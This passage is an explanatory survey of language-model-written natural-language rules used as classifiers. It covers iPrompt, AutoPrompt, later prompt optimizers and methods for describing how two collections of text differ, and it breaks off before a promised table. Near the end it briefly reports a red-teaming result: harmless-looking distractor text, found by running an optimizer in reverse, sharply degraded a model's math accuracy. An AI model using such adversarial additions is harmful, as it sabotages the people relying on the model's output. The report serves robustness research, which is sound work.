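# Natural-language rules written by language models and used as classifiers

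## Using a written rule as a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". For decades, people usually built classifiers by training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match the labels people gave to old examples. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, allow another method. A researcher shows labeled examples to such a model and asks it to write a rule in ordinary English that separates one label from the other. A language model then receives that rule along with each new input and returns a label.

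A hypothesis, or rule, is a human-readable statement about an input that lets someone predict its label. For example, a model reads a few hotel reviews from guests and a few from people paid to invent a stay, then writes "Genuine reviews mention a specific room number."

### Proposer, executor and score

The proposer is the language model that writes candidate rules from examples. The executor, which some papers call the verifier or the interpreter, applies a rule to an input and returns a label. It is usually a second language model or a second call to the same one. The candidates are then ranked by a score, most often the share of labeled examples that the executor labels correctly with the rule in its prompt.

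In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used a proposer whose prompt held only five samples from each of two groups of text. Ten texts allow little more than a guess, so they had another model check each guess on a much larger sample. They defined a rule by how people would apply it. For a phrase s such as "is longer in sentence length", h_s(x₁, x₀) equals 1 if people consider text x₁ more s than text x₀, and 0 otherwise. The best phrase is the one with the highest classification accuracy, which is the expected value of h_s(x₁, x₀) when x₁ is drawn at random from one group and x₀ from the other. The executor is a less expensive substitute for the people in this definition, and its judgments can differ from theirs in many ways.

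A rule is best judged by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct labels on examples that played no part in writing or choosing it, because a worthless rule can score well by chance on the examples used to choose it. Suppose a proposer writes sixty rules that are each right half the time, and a researcher tests them all on the same twenty examples. If the rules err independently, the chance that at least one of them gets fifteen or more right is about 70%.

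### Numbers, examples and explanations after the fact

When a written rule is used as a classifier, its parameters are words, whereas a trained classifier's parameters are numbers, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) freeze a large language model and learn its prompt, starting from an empty rulebook. Whenever a rule fires on an example and gives the wrong label, one model call looks for an exception and another rewrites the rule to include it. If no rule fires and the default label is wrong, the same two steps produce a new rule. A search then picks the small set of rules that does best on separate validation data.

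Few-shot prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researcher puts labeled examples in the prompt, with no written rule, and asks for the label of a new text. This often works well, but any generalization the model makes isn't written down, and the model may generalize less than one would think. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added to each prompt the labeled texts most similar to the new one. Scores rose sharply on two of their three tasks of sorting political texts. On those two, taking the most common label among the retrieved examples, without querying the language model, gave 74% to 93% of the gain.

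An explanation written after a prediction is different from a rule used to make it, though the two can look the same on the page. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the usual case, in which a model too complicated to follow makes the prediction and a separate, simpler model imitates it. She argues that the imitation can't be perfect, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, and that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so people can't trust either model.

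A rule can match a model's outputs almost perfectly without describing how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a rule based on race could closely match the model's outputs even though the model doesn't use race. She proposes instead using a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A written rule used as a classifier seems to be such a model, but whether it is depends on what executes the rule.

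### Does it predict, is it true, does anything follow from it

A rule can predict held-out labels accurately without being the rule that generated them. "Genuine reviews are longer" might do as well as the room-number rule on one collection, because the paid writers there wrote short reviews, and then fail on the next one. Recovery means finding the rule that generated the labels. Nobody knows that rule for real data, so experimenters label texts by a rule of their own and check whether the proposer finds it. Recovery also depends on the executor, because its outputs determine how the candidate rules are ranked. Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, point out that such a search cannot recover the right prompt if the model fails at the task even when given that prompt.

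Rule fidelity is whether the executor's output follows from the text of the rule rather than from the model's own habits or the names of the labels. The main other influence on the output is the model prior, which is what a language model already expects about a task before it sees any examples. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) measured this prior by asking each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then computing how close the answer came to each dataset's official definition. These definitions vary widely. Hate speech requires an attack on someone's identity, for example, while toxicity in online games covers any disruptive behavior. Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, a closer match went with higher accuracy (a partial correlation of 0.41, after controlling for the dataset). The correlation is moderate, but it means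 that some of a model's apparent skill at following a definition comes from having already agreed with it.

A test can show whether a model follows a written rule rather than its prior only when the two give different labels, so Mishra and colleagues created such cases by shuffling definitions among labels. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B's answers matched the shuffled definitions 10.75% of the time and the original label names 55.80% of the time.

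Following a written rule accurately doesn't make up for flaws in the rule. In a simulation from *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), an incomplete written definition biased the final estimate even as the model's labeling error fell toward zero, and no later correction could remove the bias.

### The arithmetic

Take 1,000 hotel reviews and a rule that gives the correct label for 900 of them. The executor returns the rule's label 80% of the time and the opposite label otherwise, and its slips have nothing to do with whether the rule is right. Of the 900 reviews, 720 come out correct. Of the 100 where the rule is wrong, 20 come out correct by accident, because with two labels a slip away from the wrong one lands on the right one. That makes 740, or

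0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If a rule is right on a share r of cases and the executor follows it on a share f, accuracy is r·f + (1 − r)(1 − f). A rule that is right on 90% of cases and followed on 80% therefore has an accuracy of 74%, and so does a rule that is right on 80% and followed on 90%. Accuracy alone can't tell a researcher whether to fix the rule or the executor. It can also lead them to choose the wrong rule. A cruder rule that is right on only 80% of cases, but so easy to apply that the executor follows it on 95%, scores 77% and beats the rule that is right on 90%. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery with language models, warns that researchers may keep invalid hypotheses and discard valid ones when hypotheses are applied unreliably.

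When a language model departs from a rule, it is more likely to depart toward the answer it already expected, which is more misleading than slipping at random. Suppose the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", and the rule is "Positive reviews have an even number of words", which is right half the time. The model follows the word count on one review in ten. It judges the rest as it would have without any rule, and gets 92% of those right. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.878, and anyone who trusts that figure will wrongly conclude that word counts predict sentiment. Two simple checks reveal the mistake. With no rule in the prompt, the same model scores 92%, so the rule slightly lowers accuracy. The opposite rule, with "odd" in place of "even", also scores 87.8%.

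The table lists these cases and two more in which the rule is good and the prior is strong. In every case, the executor's departures from the rule are assumed to be unrelated to whether the rule or the prior is right on a given input.

| Rule is right on | Executor follows it on | Otherwise the executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | returns the other label | 74.0% |
| 80% | 90% | returns the other label | 74.0% |
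| 80% | 95% | returns the other label | 77.0% |
| 50% | 10% | uses its prior, right on 92% | 87.8% |
| 90% | 80% | uses its prior, right on 92% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 20% | uses its prior, right on 92% | 91.6% |

In the last two rows, accuracy rises even though fidelity falls from 80% to 20%. I made these figures up, but Mishra and colleagues saw something similar when they trained real models further on each dataset's own labels. Ordinary scores improved in all six combinations of model and dataset, while adherence to shuffled definitions rose reliably in only one.

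### What a readable classifier is good for

Courts in the United States use a proprietary tool called COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. The tool also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects many judges don't know this. Nobody outside the company can check how it weights the factors. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin coauthored, gives a one-sentence rule as an alternative. The rule predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three priors, and no rearrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about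 as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can read the rule and dispute it, and a legislator who objects to the clause about young men can remove it and measure the effect on accuracy.

Rules in natural language extend this to conditions that no column in a table records. One rule that Zhou and colleagues learned from hospital discharge summaries predicts readmission for a cancer patient who goes home while the disease is still unstable or under intensive treatment, with a written exception for stable patients who have not started treatment. A doctor could read this rule and disagree with it. Zhou and colleagues also made each rule apply independently of the others. In an ordered list, by contrast, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it do, so a person has to keep all of those in mind to know what it covers, and an edit near the top can change the effect of every rule below.

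A written rule is useful as a classifier only if changing its text changes the predictions. If the model applying the rule answers from its prior instead, debating the wording has no effect on the predictions. Casanova and colleagues found that definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning together corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the task's name.

A written rule also has to mean the same thing to every person or model that applies it. Zhong and colleagues concede that there is no canonical way to interpret natural language. In an example from He and Chen, an English speaker who reads "Sam is a dragon" infers that Sam is dangerous, while a Chinese speaker infers that Sam brings good fortune. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two models had trouble at the same boundary between "credit-sharing", "credit-claiming" and "descriptive" texts but put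 the texts they misclassified in different classes, apparently because the written definitions left room for judgment.

The classifier must also apply the written rule when it runs. Zhou and colleagues use their rulebook to produce worked reasoning, train a small model on that reasoning, and then train it further, beyond the rulebook. On the readmission task, macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) rises from 0.597 with the rulebook in the prompt to 0.652 at the end of training. But the final model uses its learned weights, without the rulebook. By Rudin's standard, the rulebook then describes how the model learned, and someone would have to check separately that the model still follows it.

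One way to avoid the fidelity problem is to write the rules as code, which a computer applies exactly as written. Language models do this in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), and the paper reports that their rules beat those of an older search method by large margins on text. But code needs every condition spelled out, which is hard for a condition like "the disease is still unstable".

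### Where the idea comes from

Readable classifiers predate language models by decades. Angelino and colleagues trace their method to the decision-tree programs CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) and to Rivest's 1987 work on decision lists. A decision list gives a case the label of the first condition it meets, or a default label if it meets none. If-statements apply the list, so nobody had to check whether the rule was being followed.

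Language models made it possible to write the conditions in prose, but researchers soon questioned whether the models followed it. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, found that most of the models they tested did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with useful ones. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, found that humans also ignored irrelevant instructions. But when the instructions were deliberately misleading, humans followed them faithfully and models did not.

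In 2022, research moved from having language models follow instructions to having them write instructions. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few input-output pairs and asked it for the instruction that would turn each input into its output. They proposed searching through natural-language descriptions as an alternative to learning by fitting continuous parameters. To score an instruction, they gave it to a language model and measured how often the outputs were correct, which they called execution accuracy. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, reached 65.7% of human performance on this measure, against 9.8% for the original GPT-3. Execution accuracy could misjudge an instruction because the model given the instruction did not always follow it. On a task about plurals the model ignored the written rule, and on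 one about passive sentences an unrelated instruction scored well.

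## iPrompt: searching for a short prompt that explains a dataset

Honovich and colleagues asked a model for an instruction and then measured how well it worked. iPrompt, which Singh and colleagues introduced in the same year, repeats both steps many times, and each round builds on the best prompts so far. The result is a short English prompt that should describe how a dataset's inputs relate to its outputs.

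### The objective

The data are n pairs of inputs and outputs, (x¹, y¹) to (xⁿ, yⁿ), and the language model's weights stay fixed. iPrompt searches for the string

ŝ = argmax over s in S of Σᵢ f(render(s, xⁱ, yⁱ)).

The render function combines a candidate s and one example into a single text. The function f is the log-probability the model gives that text, and the part of the text that matters is the correct output. S is the set of fluent strings.

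Suppose the dataset consists of sums, such as the input "2 5" with the output "7". With "Sum the numbers" in the prompt, the model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on each of three examples, for a total log-probability of 3 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.67. With "Return the output", it might give 0.1 each time, for a total of −6.9, so "Sum the numbers" scores higher.

The method assumes that an accurate description makes the correct output more probable, because the formula doesn't measure accuracy directly. Singh and colleagues checked this assumption on four arithmetic tasks by filling the blank in "Return the ___ of the inputs" with a keyword, trying all four keywords on each task. Small models did badly with every keyword. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the much larger GPT-3 were accurate only when the keyword matched the task. This is encouraging, but the test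 used only four well-defined keywords, while a real search has to choose among a vast number of strings.

### The loop

There are too many fluent strings to score them all, so iPrompt searches locally. On the sums, the model reads a few examples and continues the text, which might produce "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output". The algorithm scores all four with the objective and keeps "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". It then cuts each at a random point, leaving "Combine" and "Sum", and has the model write new endings. The candidates now include "Combine both arguments" and "Sum the numbers". The algorithm scores these and repeats the cycle until the score stops improving.

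The score doesn't reward fluency, but the prompts are readable because a language model writes all of them as ordinary continuations. In the experiments, the algorithm kept eight candidates at each step and generated four continuations of each. The kept candidates had to start with different tokens (words or pieces of words), which prevented the search from settling on one phrasing.

Singh and colleagues then removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. They measured recovery by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct prompt in the ranked list, averaged over tasks. A score of 1 means that a correct prompt always came first. Without repeated rounds, recovery on arithmetic fell from 0.557 to 0.075. Hiding the data from the proposer lowered it only to 0.400, since the scoring step still used the data, but on a set of language tasks the same change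 lowered recovery from 0.278 to 0.015. The executor mattered more than the proposer. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter proposer in place of GPT-J lowered recovery from 0.418 to 0.399, while using an executor of that size lowered it to 0.211.

Adding labeled examples to the prompt during scoring reduced recovery on arithmetic to 0.071. When the examples already show the model what to do, the wording of the candidate makes little difference, so good and bad descriptions get similar scores.

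### AutoPrompt, the unreadable rival

The main comparison was with *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), an older method that pursues the same objective but doesn't require fluent prompts. It was designed to find out what a pretrained model had already learned, so people didn't need to be able to read the prompts. AutoPrompt adds a few "trigger" tokens to every input, followed by a blank for the model to fill. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements for a given trigger token would most raise the probability of the correct label, then tries the most promising ones and keeps the best.

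On SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, the best prompt for the model RoBERTa was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and the blank. With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible handwritten prompt, "this movie was" and a blank.

### What iPrompt recovered

GPT-J wrote and scored the prompts, which were limited to six tokens. The 40 tasks came from three collections and all had known answers. Ten were arithmetic, and twenty came from *Instruction Induction*. The other ten were language tasks that the paper labels "Allen NLI", such as naming a country's capital or judging whether a dish is vegetarian. Plain decoding, the simplest baseline, asks for a description once without searching, as Honovich and colleagues did. The table shows how often the top-ranked prompt was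 correct, then the mean reciprocal rank.

| Collection | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Plain decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60%, 0.69 | 13%, 0.14 | 3%, 0.08 |
| Language tasks | 37%, 0.41 | 7%, 0.07 | 1%, 0.06 |
| Instruction induction | 28%, 0.35 | 8%, 0.09 | 1%, 0.04 |

A prompt counted as correct if it contained one of a few keywords, which for addition were "add", "sum" and "+". iPrompt's prompt for addition was "Create a function named 'sum", cut off by the token limit. AutoPrompt's was ">:Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish", which would also pass if the check ignores capital letters. Four doctoral students also rated the prompts for readability and accuracy. On a normalized scale, iPrompt got 60% on arithmetic and AutoPrompt 25%. So the ranking of the methods probably holds, though the keyword percentages are a poor measure of how good the descriptions were.

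The executor's ability limits all of these results. Even with the correct prompt, GPT-J solved only 54% of the arithmetic examples and 9% of the language ones, and iPrompt did best on the tasks GPT-J could do. iPrompt still ranked a correct prompt first on 37% of the language tasks, probably because its score is the probability of the right answer, which can rise even when GPT-J still answers wrongly.

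Prompts found with GPT-J also worked on larger models. On arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 62.1% with iPrompt's prompts, 40.8% with AutoPrompt's, 28.4% with no prompt and 76.0% with the correct prompts. But on the language tasks, it scored only 11.7% with iPrompt's prompts, compared with 37.6% with the correct ones.

Singh and colleagues also tried iPrompt on scientific data, using Galactica, a science model. For chemical compounds labeled by whether they were toxic to one of twelve biological targets, the top prompt contained "tox" 67% of the time. It never did when the model was given no compounds or labels. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the compound names alone might lead Galactica to produce "tox".

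Raw protein sequences were harder. In one dataset, the proteins differed in whether their database entry mentioned the cytoplasm or the membrane, and a correct keyword appeared among the top twenty prompts 83% of the time, compared with 23% for the baseline. The other dataset contrasted RNA-binding with ATP-binding proteins, and a correct keyword appeared in the top twenty 33% of the time, with error bars that overlap the baseline's.

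The last trial used brain scans of one person listening to stories. For each small region of the brain, Singh and colleagues took the fifteen words that produced the strongest responses in a model of that region and used iPrompt to find the category they shared. "Material" and "color" came up most often. Regions that scored high on these categories lay near one another on the brain's surface, although the method had no information about location. There is no correct answer to compare these categories with, and Singh and colleagues left testing such explanations on new scans to later brain studies.

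### High scores without a description

For sentiment, Singh and colleagues allowed prompts of up to twelve tokens and tested four datasets. With GPT-J, iPrompt's prompts scored between 79.3% and 87.9%, while the average human-written prompt scored between 27.0% and 66.0%. With GPT-3, iPrompt beat the human prompts on two of the four datasets.

But the best prompt iPrompt found for IMDB movie reviews was "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my", and for SST-2 it was "It is clear from the sentence that all three actors have something". Neither prompt mentions sentiment. Singh and colleagues note that iPrompt often recreates pieces of the dataset's examples. These two prompts are fluent and they work, apparently because "positive" or "negative" comes naturally after them, but they don't explain the labels. The human-written prompt "What is the sentiment expressed in this text?" explains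 them much better.

A different failure appeared on 54 datasets where the task was to state how two groups of text differ and the outputs were "yes" and "no". Many of GPT-J's top prompts described the answers rather than the texts, such as "sentence ends with 'no'". With Galactica in place of GPT-J, iPrompt ranked a correct description first 4.3% of the time, compared with 5.2% for plain decoding.

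### Why the best prompts can be gibberish

AutoPrompt is not the only method that produces unintelligible prompts. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that they could replace many natural prompts with unintelligible ones that produce similar behavior, even in other models. According to *Unnatural language processing* (2023), such prompts activate different units inside the network than human-written ones do. So an unintelligible prompt probably can't be translated back into a plain instruction.

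In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a question q from its answer a, and they attribute gibberish results to the objective. The usual method minimizes −log P(a|q), which favors any string that makes the answer likely, and there are far more strange strings than sensible ones. They instead minimize −log P(a|q) − log P(q), where P(q) is the probability that a language model gives the question itself. P(q) is the Bayesian prior, and leaving it out amounts to treating gibberish and English as equally plausible before seeing the answer.

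They compared methods on 371 question-answer pairs with a small Llama model. A gradient search without the prior found prompts that made the answer far more probable than the real question did but were nearly unreadable. With the prior added, its prompts were still noticeably less fluent than real questions. A sampler succeeded by replacing, inserting or deleting words, drawing the new words from a language model, and accepting or rejecting each edit by the combined probability. Its prompts were the most fluent of all, though they made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did. iPrompt similarly gets its fluency by having a language model write the candidates.

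But a fluent prompt can still have the wrong meaning. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that when Melamed's group added a fluency term to its search, the prompts read well but didn't resemble the original questions.

### Prompt optimizers since 2023

Newer models follow ordinary instructions so well that replacing hand-written prompts with machine-made gibberish has become "somewhat obsolete", according to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). Researchers kept searching for better prompts, but these were now longer and in plain English. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, used written criticism instead of iPrompt's random cuts to sentences. A model reads the errors a prompt made on a small batch of data and describes what is wrong with the prompt. The method then edits the prompt to address the criticism and uses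 beam search to keep several of the best versions.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) developed this further in *GEPA*, an optimizer that shows a model the full record of a run, including the reasoning, tool calls and any error messages, and asks it to revise the prompt. It also keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation example, so that a search stuck on one idea can continue from another. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 53.03 to 65.22, while TextGrad, an optimizer closer to Pryzant's, reached 59.14. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, GEPA's prompts averaged 54.85, compared with 48.91 for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. They did not beat reinforcement learning on the AIME mathematics problems.

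The prompts are much longer and more detailed than iPrompt's six tokens. In a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, the prompt for the second search started as one line naming the inputs and the output, and the optimized version runs to about a page. It includes an observation that the documents from the first search often cover only one entity, advice against rephrasing the original question, and an example of a question about a region where the first search returned only the population of one parish. A person can learn something about the task from reading it. *GFlowPO* (2026) describes the same tendency on simpler tasks, where optimized prompts spell out decision criteria that the manual prompts left implicit.

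### Do the long prompts explain anything?

The score measures how well the whole prompt works, so a high score doesn't show that any single sentence in it is true. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separately tested the eight sections of a successful prompt for a logic puzzle about who is lying. The section that mattered most told the model never to accept "unknown" too early, because these puzzles always have definite answers. In fact, a character's honesty is occasionally impossible to determine, and "unknown" is then the right answer.

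That claim is false, but it raised accuracy because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". The claim came from another model, which had made a mistake about one puzzle while grading the answers. When the optimizer worked from the true answers instead, it typically wrote softer, more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches first. With that advice, the model often still gave up early, and the prompt scored lower.

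Melcer and colleagues also deliberately gave the optimizer wrong answers and found no significant drop in test accuracy across three tasks. Their simpler setups, with 30 trials each, had a 79% chance of detecting a large drop, but the setups that checked each new prompt on validation data had only five trials and would have missed most drops. They suspect that optimizers mostly learn general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely learn anything from a particular question. If an optimizer given wrong labels produces a prompt that is about as good, the prompt can't be explaining the labels. This result probably depends on the task, since Claude could already handle science questions and logic puzzles, whereas iPrompt's recovery on language tasks collapsed when the proposer couldn't see the data.

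A readable prompt can also work for reasons unrelated to what it states, and even misleading instructions can work. Agrawal and colleagues ran their optimizer in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. Adding remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%.

Longer prompts are also easier to overfit. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a prompt's score on a sample carries over to new data from the same source if the sample is much larger than the prompt is long. A few examples may be enough to check a six-token prompt, but a page-long prompt needs many more. *TextReg* (2026) reports that optimized prompts tend to grow longer and collect narrow instructions that fit particular examples. It also reports that these prompts can hold up on new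 data from the same source while getting worse on related tasks. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), gains on one benchmark often failed to carry over to another. Prompts seem to transfer better between models. Those that Agrawal and colleagues optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points on the same six benchmarks, which suggests that the prompts contain information about the tasks and don't only exploit quirks of one model.

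Accuracy also depends on which examples the optimizer has seen. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), it was 95.3% when the optimizer received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

A dataset may also have no single good explanation. *p1* (2026) finds that a prompt that helps on one example may hurt on another, so the candidates' average scores become hard to tell apart on large and varied datasets. One solution is to use several prompts, as in later decision trees that run iPrompt at their nodes.

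Other researchers restrict what the optimizer may write. *Promptimizer* (2025), a tool that lets people filter content by their own standards, allows the optimizer only to add or change rubrics for what to include or leave out. Zhou and colleagues, whose rulebook for hospital readmissions appeared earlier, call the output of ordinary prompt optimizers readable but unstructured. They store each rule's output on every validation example, so they can score any combination of rules without calling the model again and trace each decision to a specific rule. This makes bad rules much easier to find, but it wouldn't catch a false rule that happens to raise the score, like the one about "unknown", because the search still chooses rules by how many labels they get right.

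## Describing how two collections of text differ

iPrompt did poorly when the task was to state how two groups of text differ. Zhong and colleagues built their 2022 system for exactly that task. It takes two collections of text and returns a few short phrases, such as "is military-related", that fit one collection better than the other. The collections can be almost anything, such as this year's and last year's tweets about the pandemic, or texts that activate a neuron and texts that don't.

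### Scoring a comparison

Their system compares two texts at a time, because a phrase like "is longer in sentence length" means little when applied to one text. If the two collections are D₁ and D₀, the classification accuracy introduced earlier is

CA(s) = E[h_s(x₁, x₀)], with x₁ drawn at random from D₁ and x₀ from D₀.

The executor, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, estimates h_s, which is people's verdict on whether x₁ is more s than x₀. It answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" twice, with the two texts in either order. If Q is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the estimate for one pair is

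½ (Q(s, x₁, x₀) − Q(s, x₀, x₁) + 1).

Ties count for half a point, so a model that outputs "yes" for every text scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Suppose 60% of the texts in D₁ and 20% of those in D₀ are about the military. If we draw one text at random from each collection, only the D₁ text is about the military 48% of the time, and only the D₀ text is 8% of the time. The other 44% of pairs are ties, so the accuracy of "is military-related" is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

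### Sixty candidates from ten texts at a time

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for five texts from each collection. Since the two collections usually overlap, five random texts might not show the difference. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained another model, RoBERTa-Large, to guess which collection a text came from, and used its confidence to find typical texts. They drew ten random sets each from the 5% of texts it was most confident about, the top 20% and the whole collection. GPT-3 wrote two candidate descriptions for each set, 60 in total.

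A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second can't be checked on a single pair of texts because it describes a whole group. The system blocks words like "group" and cuts each completion at the first comma or period. UnifiedQA then scores all 60 candidates on 400 random pairs, and the user sees the best five.

No training data existed for proposing hypotheses or for judging which texts fit them, so Zhong and colleagues made some. They wrote ten hypotheses and, with GPT-3's help, expanded the list to 302, including "loves school" and "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 wrote texts to fit each hypothesis, and three crowdworkers checked every text. The researchers trained the proposer to produce a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that don't, and the executor to tell which of two texts fits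 a hypothesis better.

### How close the descriptions came

The test used 54 real classification tasks, each with at least one human description of the positive class. Zhong and colleagues rated five descriptions from each system without knowing which system wrote them. They gave an A to a description that meant mostly the same as a human one, and a B to one that was close but different, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". A C was for descriptions that were correlated but different in meaning, such as "people need shelter" and "there is an earthquake", and a D was for unrelated ones. The table counts the best rating among each system's five descriptions.

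| System | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) alone | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| With reranking | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| With reranking and fine-tuning | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| The same with GPT-3 (175 billion) | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |

A proposer that could only repeat the 302 training hypotheses got an A or B on 19% of tasks, so memorization can't explain the results. But the 76% figure counts the best of five descriptions. Counting only the top-ranked description, the best system got an A or B on 59% of tasks and an A on 24%, so its first description was usually related to the right answer but seldom matched it. The executor probably accounts for some of the errors, because its accuracy at separating the two classes was well below 1 even when Zhong and colleagues gave it the human description.

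### What the datasets turned out to contain

Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective text. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". These descriptions were more accurate than the label names. Zhong and colleagues reread the 2004 paper that introduced the dataset and found that its creators had taken 5,000 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 5,000 sentences from IMDb plot summaries.

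In the 54-task test, however, these two descriptions had received two of the best system's six D ratings, because the human descriptions mentioned opinions and objectivity. Similarity to a human description is an imperfect measure of recovery, since the human can be wrong about what generated the labels.

The system also found shortcuts, which are features that predict a label for the wrong reason. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. When the system compared only the second sentences, it found that the contradictions more often contained "a negative statement". Researchers already knew about this shortcut, which lets a model guess the label without the first sentence.

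On a spam dataset, the system found that spam messages had more hyperlinks. To test whether this mattered, Zhong and colleagues gave ten of their own research messages, all containing links, to a classifier that was 99% accurate on the dataset. It labeled all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed. This is good evidence, even with only ten messages, because it shows what the classifier does. They acknowledge, though, that their executor couldn't detect hyperlinks as reliably as a simple program could, and that the finding came mostly from the proposer.

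They also tried the system on ten clusters of sentences from Wikipedia. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description, and crowdworkers judged how well it separated that cluster from the others. His descriptions averaged 0.77 and the system's averaged 0.80. But he chose the best of the system's five phrases for each cluster, so the 0.80 measures the system with a person's help.

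### D5 and the user's goal

Two collections of text usually differ in many ways, most of them uninteresting to the person comparing them. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues added a written goal to the input and called the task D5 (*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, 2023). For example, a doctor might supply patients' reports on two drugs with the goal "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". A useful result would be that patients on drug A more often mention "feelings of paranoia".

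D5 judges a hypothesis by its validity and its relevance to the goal. Validity is

V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)],

where T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that h is true of the text x, and the averages run over collections A and B. In the military example, V is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. For yes-or-no properties the older measure equals (1 + V)/2, so the two contain the same information. Relevance is a separate rating from 0 to 2. If the goal is to learn how the writing style of high-scoring and low-scoring essays differs, "achieves higher scores" has perfect validity but no relevance.

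Zhong and colleagues tested whether the system could recover known differences using 300 synthetic problems, each with two planted differences. For example, collection A might be entirely in English and mostly about sports, while B is entirely in French and mostly about art. If the goal concerns topic, "is sports-related" is correct and "is in English" is a distractor. With GPT-4 proposing hypotheses, the goal in the prompt and a model choosing the highest-scoring hypothesis, the system was right on 27% of problems. Accuracy fell to 15% without the goal, to 8% with the goal but a random choice among the hypotheses, and to 5% with neither.

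The best version still missed the planted answer almost three times out of four, probably in part because the score measures only validity and the distractor separates the collections perfectly. If even one candidate mentions the language, it is likely to win. The goal also helped on real problems, where the researchers rated 79% of the proposed hypotheses fully relevant with the goal and 52% without it.

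### Sixty guesses and one threshold

D5 also proposes 60 hypotheses and then tests them, which makes false findings likely unless the tests account for the number of hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real difference. If none of the 60 hypotheses describes a real difference and a researcher keeps every one with a p-value below 0.05, each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so on average 60 × 0.05 = 3 pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. These false findings will be hard to spot because a language model wrote them to sound plausible.

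The Bonferroni correction reduces spurious findings by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 60 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, and the expected number of spurious findings falls to 0.05. Another way to reduce them is to retest the hypotheses that passed, using new texts. If three false hypotheses pass the first test, an average of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 pass the second.

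Both remedies also discard some true hypotheses. The last column of the table shows how often a true hypothesis is kept if it is right on 55% of pairs, treating each pair as an independent yes-or-no trial.

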